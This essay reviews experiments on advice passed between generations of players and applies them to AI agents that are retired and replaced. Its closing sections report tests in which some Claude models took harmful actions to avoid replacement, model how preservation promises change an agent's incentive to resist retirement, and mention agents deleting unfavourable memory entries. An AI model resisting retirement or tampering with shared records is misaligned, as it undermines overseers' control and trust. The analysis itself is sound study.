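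The end of the first convention is surprising, because a row player couldn't gain by breaking it. A row player who followed it earned 50 plus half of the successor's 50, or 75 in total. One who chose 1 instead would earn nothing immediately and, even if the convention changed at once, would get only half of the successor's 150, which is also 75. Yet row players chose 1 in 32 of the 42 generations from 25 to 66, and in 19 of those 32 both players earned nothing.

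Advice helped to preserve conventions. After a match, players nearly always told their successors to make the same choice, even when the outcome favoured the other side. But successors followed advice only about 70 per cent of the time. After a match on 2, the column player's favourite, the next row player chose 2 in 19 of 30 cases and the next column player in 26 of 30. The convention survived to the next generation 63 per cent of the time. At that rate, a convention lasts less than three generations on average.

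Players disadvantaged by a convention tended to give more reasons for following it. In the first 24 generations, 14 row players explained their suggestion by what the opponent was likely to do or think, compared with four column players. Some messages were less helpful; one column player wrote only, "Read the history and do accordingly."

None of the messages described a punishment for later generations to carry out. Schotter and Sopher looked for such strategies because players would have had to explain them to their successors, but found the advice overwhelmingly short-sighted. Punishments are less useful in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma, so their absence from the advice doesn't show that people would never teach them. Still, the folk theorems for retiring players rely on newcomers learning such strategies.

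### Why players followed advice

Advisers knew hardly more than their successors. In the main treatment, an adviser had played once and read one earlier message, but adviser and successor had otherwise seen the same history. Players also did not know what advice their opponents had received. Schotter and Sopher call it a puzzle that private messages helped people to coordinate.

Part of the explanation may be that the players were too optimistic. After reading the advice but before choosing, they estimated how likely the opponent was to make each choice. A player does better by choosing their own favourite outcome if the opponent has more than a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. By their own estimates, row players should have given way in only 26 of the 81 generations, and column players in only 15. Pairs who acted on these estimates would usually have insisted on different outcomes and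 earned nothing.

Predecessors often advised players to give way. Players followed advice in 32 of the 62 cases where it conflicted with the best response to their own estimates, and in 79 of the 98 cases where the two agreed. If everyone had followed advice, they would have reproduced 30 of the 47 successful matches, compared with only 16 if everyone had acted on their own estimates.

Players with the full history could have used it to correct their optimism, but their estimates had little connection with what earlier opponents had done. A record of past choices is useful only if people know what to conclude from it. After pairs had repeatedly coordinated on the column player's favourite, one row player might keep to the convention while another might decide it was time for a change.

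### Bargaining and trust

The same subjects also played two games in which one player moves first. In the ultimatum game, a sender offers a receiver part of 100 francs. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, a selfish receiver accepts any positive offer, so the sender offers almost nothing.

But other divisions can become conventions. Suppose receivers refuse any offer below 40 and senders expect this. Senders then offer 40, and the result is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. It is not subgame perfect, because a receiver offered 10 would earn more by accepting. *Creating Culture in the Lab*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, treats culture as the shared beliefs that select one of these equilibria and pass it on.

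*Conventional Behavior and Bargaining* (Schotter, 2023) reports that advice helped players form a convention. In their messages, senders rarely justified their offers as fair, while receivers did appeal to fairness to justify refusing. An experiment without written advice could show that senders made generous offers, but not whether they did so out of fairness or because they expected receivers to refuse smaller ones.

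In the trust game, a sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver. The experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Schotter and Sopher (2006), in *Trust and trustworthiness in games*, found that advice made senders pass less but made receivers return more. The players' combined earnings depend only on how much the sender passes, so advice lowered them. The study also found that trustworthy behaviour led to more trust, but could not show that trust led to more trustworthy behaviour.

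Advice can pass on caution as well as cooperation. A sender who loses money can warn their successor not to send any, and a successor who follows that advice will never find out whether the next receiver would have been more generous.

### Advice that everyone hears

In the minimum-effort game, each player's earnings depend on their own effort and on the lowest effort in the group. Suppose each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. If everyone chooses 7, each earns 7, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns 1. Both outcomes are equilibria, but if one player chooses 1 while the others choose 7, the others each lose 5.

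Suppose each player in a group of five will choose either 1 or 7. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that the other four will all choose it too. If their choices are independent, each must choose 7 with a probability of at least 84 per cent. A private message recommending 7 may not be enough, because its reader doesn't know what the others have read.

*Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, 2009) compared private advice with advice that was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, knew that the others knew it, and so on. Groups whose advice was common knowledge reached the best equilibrium.

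Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, asked whether advice could do the same when players gain by not cooperating. Groups of five played for ten rounds in New Zealand, the United States and India. In each round, every player had 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so a contributed token returned only 0.4 to its owner. Each player would earn 20 per round if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed. As usual, each player also earned half of what their successor made.

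Some groups received no advice. In other groups, each player saw only their own predecessor's advice. In others still, all five players received a sheet with the advice of the whole previous group. In the common-knowledge groups, the experimenter also read this sheet aloud. The table shows average contributions as a share of the tokens available.

| Advice | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
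| None | 50% | 63% | 36% |
| Private | 48% | 68% | 24% |
| Shared sheet | 38% | 65% | 9% |
| Shared sheet, read aloud | 64% | 75% | 46% |

Advice raised contributions only when the experimenter read it aloud. In the last round, 30 per cent of the players who heard it still contributed everything, compared with none of those who had only the shared sheet.

Contributions and advice in the treatments diverged over the generations, although at each location every treatment began with advice from the same founding group. With the shared sheet, average contributions fell from 38 per cent in the first generation to 31 and then 15 per cent. The average suggestion for the first round fell from 7 tokens to about 3, and the most common suggestion was to contribute nothing. When the experimenter read the advice aloud, average contributions rose from 63 to 75 per cent and then fell to 70, while the average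 suggestion rose from 8.4 tokens to 9.3. Players advised their successors to contribute everything if they had seen cooperation succeed, and nothing if they had seen it fail.

Chaudhuri and colleagues separated the effect of reading advice aloud from the effect of better advice by giving eight new groups the same messages. The four groups that heard the messages contributed 64.5 per cent, and the four that only read them contributed 51.5 per cent. This difference of 13 percentage points is about half the gap between the two treatments in the main experiment. Differences in what the advisers wrote probably account for much of the rest.

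It isn't obvious why reading the advice aloud matters. The instructions, which the experimenter also read out, already told players with the shared sheet that everyone had the same advice. Hearing the advice may have made them more confident that the others had paid attention to it, or it may have sounded like the experimenter was endorsing it.

Beliefs about the rest of the group mattered. About 53 per cent of the players who received advice contributed within one token of the average contribution they expected from the group. If such players expect high contributions at the start, they contribute a lot themselves, and others who match what they see will do the same. The evidence about how advice changes over time is weaker because it comes from a few lines of groups, including only two with the shared sheet.

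An experimenter can also choose which advice newcomers see. In *Breeding Cooperation* (2019), later generations of players in a public-goods experiment received the most cooperative advice that earlier players had written. This raised their contributions, and they also encouraged cooperation more in their conversations during the game. An organization might produce a similar effect by choosing which veterans train its recruits, though the recruits would then get an overly favourable picture of the past.

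### Paying people to care about their successors

The experimenters, including Schotter and Sopher, pay players for their successors' earnings, so players always have a stake in how their successors do. In theoretical models, however, players may lack this concern. The managers in Lagunoff and Matsui's model, for example, may care nothing for those who replace them.

Players received the payment in all three treatments, so it doesn't explain why advice helped more than history in the battle of the sexes. But the advice might not have worked without the payment. Players knew that their adviser would profit from their success, so they had good reason to trust the message. The results therefore provide little evidence about the cover-ups and false warnings in the theories of unverifiable messages, where a predecessor may want to mislead a newcomer.

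Paying players half of what their successors earn may also change how they play. Suppose a receiver in the ultimatum game refuses an offer of 10, and the refusal makes the next sender offer 40 instead of 10. The receiver loses 10 but gains 15, half of the successor's extra 30. A selfish player might therefore refuse a low offer to make more money, while saying that the offer was unfair.

In the public-goods game, the payment affects what players should recommend, but it gives them no direct reason to contribute, because their successors start afresh in a new group. A selfish adviser writing in private should suggest contributing nothing, since each token contributed lowers the successor's earnings by 0.6. A selfish adviser whose message reaches the whole group should ask for full contributions if everyone is likely to comply, because each successor gains 1 when all five contribute one more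 token. But private advisers suggested between 6 and 8 tokens on average, while the most common suggestion on the shared sheets was zero. Self-interest therefore predicts the advice badly, even though the experimenters designed the payment to motivate advisers.

People follow advice even when they have no successors of their own. The eight groups that received identical messages had no successors, and the experimenters paid them 150 per cent of their own earnings instead. They still contributed more when they heard the advice read aloud. But the people who wrote those messages had been paid for their successors' results, so the comparison doesn't show what advisers without that incentive would write.

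Players can also affect later generations directly, through choices that change what those generations can earn, as greenhouse gas emissions do. Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2015) studied such games in *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments*. They compared permanent players with successive generations, only some of which had a financial interest in the future. Generations without that interest acted short-sightedly. Even when payments fully aligned players' interests with those of later generations, cooperation was harder than among permanent players, because players were less sure what others would do. History and advice could help, but they could also lead players to coordinate on an uncooperative path, much as the shared sheets did in the public-goods experiment.

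In *Cooperating with the Future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) left out any payment based on how successors did. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool was refilled for the next group. Otherwise, later groups got nothing. Players earned only what they took, so selfish players would take the maximum.

When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the resource within a few generations, mainly because a minority took far too much. If two players take 20 each, the other three can take only 10 between them without exhausting the pool. Many people were willing to leave something for strangers who could never repay them, but this didn't save the resource when too few others did the same.

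Groups consistently preserved the shared pool when they voted on how much to take. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. If three players proposed 10 and two proposed 20, everyone got 10 and the pool survived. Voting restrained the greedy minority and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. It worked only when the result bound everyone, because players who were free to ignore it could still take enough to exhaust the pool.

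## AI agents that are retired and replaced

Companies that develop AI language models release new versions several times a year and retire old ones. Anthropic's web page *Model deprecations* lists the status of each version of its Claude models. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, whose full name includes the date 5 August 2025, on 5 August 2026.

A retiring model resembles a player about to leave the game, but it isn't obvious that the model is the player. One model runs in many separate conversations at once, and most of them end long before it retires. An agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, may keep its memory when its owner switches it to a newer model. The company outlasts both. A player's life could therefore last minutes, a year or indefinitely, and different results apply in each case.

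### Generations of agents in a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment with successive generations of agents. Twelve agents, all using the same model, each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds they are paired at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so only third parties can reward a donor's generosity. Donors see what the recipient gave last time, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

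The six richest agents then stay, and six newcomers replace the others. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and scores before writing its own. The process runs for ten generations. Survivors play alongside newcomers, as in an overlapping-generations game, but how long they stay depends on their earnings, not their age.

The results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now historical, because Anthropic has retired the model. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Average earnings rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. First-generation donors gave 44 and 47 per cent of their resources in those two runs, and between 50 and 54 per cent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation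 develops only if first-generation giving passes a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

In another version of the experiment, donors could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Claude agents hardly ever did this, but their earnings rose. Gemini agents did it in 14 per cent of meetings and became poorer.

This experiment can't test the last-period problem because the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. One tenth-generation Claude strategy called for larger gifts in the final 14 per cent of rounds, the opposite of what backward induction implies, but the agent couldn't tell when those rounds had begun.

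It is also unclear how much the survival rule contributed to the rise in donations. Claude newcomers often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they learned from, so donations might have risen even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, differing only in their standing instructions, solved arithmetic problems for payment over 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's.

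Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in a market that fined agents for wrong answers. It fell from 37 to 10 per cent in a market that charged them for the length of their output, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Accuracy did not fall when agents were replaced at random (it went from 38 to 67 per cent, a change that could be due to chance), so the fall in the second market came from selection.

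The agents in this experiment had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know how the market paid them, so threats and rewards could not have influenced them, yet the population changed. If developers and users keep the agents that do well, they may get a similar result without any agent looking ahead, unlike in the folk theorems' equilibria, where players consider future payoffs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) extends this kind of selection to simulated users, who over 2,000 generations copy the choices of others whose assistants earned more.

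### When agents know which round is the last

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, did tell agents when the game would end. The study tested 25 models, mostly in games of ten rounds. In games of cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round, at least 54 per cent in each round up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

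Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round, and its later decline to 57 per cent may have been a response to its opponents' defections rather than to the approaching end. It played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated but only 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner defected. The figures are rough because the most capable models played each opponent only once in each game.

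Several other studies found late defection:

- In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation among three agents collapsed in the final rounds of a ten-round game.
- In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent began to abandon its restraint in round 9 and played its selfish best response in the last round.
- *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which two players take turns either to end it by taking a share or to pass. When passing to the end left both with nothing, GPT-5.1 mostly passed in the first half and became much more likely to take in the second. When it left them with equal shares, GPT-5.1 always passed.
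- *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent that defected in the third of three rounds because there were "no future rounds to consider for reciprocity".

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chat models with models trained to reason at length, using a donation game. When the last round was known, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, even when recipients could publicly criticise them, but some chat models still gave.

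Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in a ten-round public-goods game. Human contributions decline in this game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo found no last-round defection, even when the instructions pointed out the last round, though the models did contribute more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that the models respond to the type of game without working out what its last round implies. These models are older and fairly small, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

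The folk theorem gives a sharper prediction when the end is random. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which agents knew the chance that each round would be the last. With the payoffs used, grim trigger sustains cooperation if that chance is at most 1/2. The table shows how often two models cooperated.

| Chance that the game ends after each round | Can grim trigger work? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
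|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | No | 2% | 96% |

Strategies that scored well gained copies after each phase of a tournament. In the 75 per cent tournament, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so the population figures may be partly due to luck, but the difference in cooperation is too large to dismiss.

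*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared fixed and random endings using six models and data from an earlier experiment with people. The models cooperated 33 per cent of the time in games with no chance of continuing and 16 per cent of the time in one-round games, although the two are the same. The paper interprets this as a sign that any mention of a future makes models more cooperative. The results look different when the two Claude models are separated from the other four.

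| Average cooperation | People | Two Claude models | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10% | 31% | 9% |
| No chance of continuing | 9% | 81% | 9% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 36% | 18% |
| 75% chance of continuing | 38% | 82% | 14% |

Only the Claude models reacted strongly to the wording. The other models did not cooperate more when the game's end was random, although in theory a random end gives them a reason to, and people did cooperate more.

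An experiment tests end-game behaviour only if the agents know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent up to the last of 15 rounds. The first version of the paper compared this with backward induction, but the agents' instructions did not include the length of the game, and the revised version withdraws the comparison.

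### Payoffs that an agent tries to raise

Overlapping-generations games assume that players care about their future payoffs. In most of these experiments, that concern comes from the instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros told agents to maximise their total score, and Zhu and colleagues told them to pursue their own long-term interest. Small changes to such instructions can alter behaviour. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found that some small reasoning models favoured immediate payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them more willing to return cooperation.

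An AI agent usually pursues a goal set by its user, who will still be there after the model retires. If an agent that buys supplies for a shop acts in the shop's long-term interest, the shop is the real player, and the folk theorem for permanent players applies as long as the next agent knows how each supplier has behaved. If the agent only tries to get the best price on today's order, its last period is the end of that order, however long the model remains in service. This is an analogy, and which case applies may differ between agents.

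### Knowing the date of withdrawal

Developers' notice periods are better documented. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Until it announces a retirement date, it publishes only the earliest possible one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date was 15 October 2026, and the model was still active in early December.

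About a year after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic set the model's final retirement date, so the model can't have learned it in its original training. An agent that uses the model will know the date only if someone supplies it or the agent looks it up.

If we treat the model as the player, its retirement date is random until notice is given and known afterwards. Suppose two such players face the prisoner's dilemma, don't discount the future, and will both defect once notice has come. They can cooperate until then if the chance of receiving notice is at most 1/2 per period, the same condition as for players who leave without warning. Knowing the date prevents cooperation only during the notice period, and a final reward from those who remain could restore cooperation for most of that period.

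### Old and new versions side by side

Such a reward requires someone who will stay. In early December 2026, five versions of Claude Opus were active, from 4.6 to 5.5, so models' periods of use do overlap. But a user may run only one of them. For final rewards to be possible, old and new agents must also interact, and the newer ones must be able to treat a departing one well or badly.

All copies of a version retire on the same date. If a firm runs a whole team of agents on one version, they all leave at once, and no agent is left to reward or punish another. If the team mixes versions, departures are staggered and the folk theorems for overlapping generations become relevant. We can't tell from retirement dates alone which arrangement is more common. If an agent keeps its memory and role when its owner changes the model, it may be better to think of the agent as a player who never left.

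### What reaches the successor

Newcomers in these games need to know the past, but AI agents often inherit only a summary of it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the resulting loss. The agents explored 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played once each and passed on a note of up to 300 characters, enough to state all the rules.

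The chain learned less than the single agent with all six models. After eight generations, it had learned roughly as much as the single agent had after four attempts. Successors who received the complete record did as well as the single agent, so replacing the agent did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. In the worlds where the loss was largest, 70 to 82 per cent of it disappeared when the writer of each note could consult the full record, even though the note was no longer than before.

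Nobody in Liu's experiment had a reason to lie, so this loss is in addition to the cover-ups that arise when predecessors want to mislead. A mark of good or bad standing would easily fit in 300 characters, but the reason an old refusal was justified might be lost over eight rewritings.

Cooperation also depends on who can change the record. Liu describes systems in which agents write their own reflections and long-term memories. An agent that can delete unfavourable entries that others rely on is like the members in Pei's model, who almost never cooperate if they live long enough. A log that the user keeps and the agents cannot change avoids this problem, so the results for a full public history apply again.

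Reports from other agents can also serve as a record. In Zhu and colleagues' endless version of the donation game, four reasoning models never gave when only the two agents involved knew what had happened. When recipients could comment publicly on donors, the same models gave 69 to 100 per cent of the time. Most models also withstood two agents who always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest.

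But a longer record doesn't always help. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated less as their memory grew longer, and they interpreted the past more negatively in their written reasoning. The theory assumes that players draw the right conclusions from a record, and these agents may not have done so.

### Whether the successor has the same aims

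A line of successors who care enough about one another can behave like a permanent player. This is easiest to imagine if each model shares its predecessor's aims, but developers can change a model's behaviour from one version to the next. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6 per cent. Cooperation rose between Google's models, from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four most capable models in the study, from versions 4.5 and 4.6, all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time.

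These figures describe behavior in simple games and don't show what the agents' aims are. Still, a partner who had learned to trust one version would be unwise to trust the next without testing it. An agent that cared about its own goals might also care little about a successor trained to pursue different ones, and the results for dynasties would then not hold. Goals set by the user are more durable, because the user can give the new model the same instructions.

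### What Anthropic has promised to retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. The blogger thezvi welcomed these steps in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and had seen no other AI company go as far.

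Anthropic gave several reasons, including research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. It was also concerned about safety, because in tests with fictional scenarios some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse.

Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but has kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. In its interview, the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company has not committed to doing the same for every model.

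Such promises can affect an agent's behavior only if the agent knows about them, believes them and cares about what they offer. Even then, they differ from the final rewards in the folk theorem, because Anthropic keeps a model's weights whether it behaved well or badly, so the model has nothing to forfeit by misbehaving just before retirement.

A promise of preservation can make retirement less of a loss. Suppose an agent values staying in service at 10 and preservation at 8. An action with an even chance of preventing retirement would then gain it 1 on average, compared with 5 if retirement meant deletion. A small risk of punishment might be enough to deter the agent. Overlapping-generations games leave out the problem of agents trying to prevent their retirement, because players in these games can't postpone their departure.

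If the promise depended on good conduct, it would work more like a pension that an employee can forfeit, but it would no longer deter an agent that had already lost its reward. Anthropic is also considering giving past models some means of pursuing their interests, which could give them a larger stake than storage does. Later models might learn from how the company treated earlier ones, as employees do when they see a colleague retire, but whether this changes their behaviour is an open question.

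### Agents with nothing to lose

AI agents may have no end-of-life problem. An agent with no aims beyond its task loses nothing when it retires, and one that has learned to accept replacement has no reason to resist. Anthropic says that training models to view retirement more positively is part of the remedy for such resistance. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement when interviewed, and Claude Opus 3 said it was at peace with its own. Anthropic cautions that the setting can bias such answers, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do.

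If these agents really are indifferent to their future, the incentives that keep retiring humans cooperating won't work on them either. A bonus, for example, can't motivate an agent that doesn't want it. Such an agent's conduct on the last day will depend on its training and instructions, as it does on every other day. The Qwen models that ignored the last round would fit this description, though they may have failed to see what a last round implied.

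Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in round ten doesn't refute this view, because only the game ended there, not the model's service. An agent could accept retirement calmly and still cheat a supplier on the final order of a contract if its instructions were to spend as little as possible. Whoever gave those instructions can change them, and has reason to if the supplier's opinion will matter after the agent is retired.
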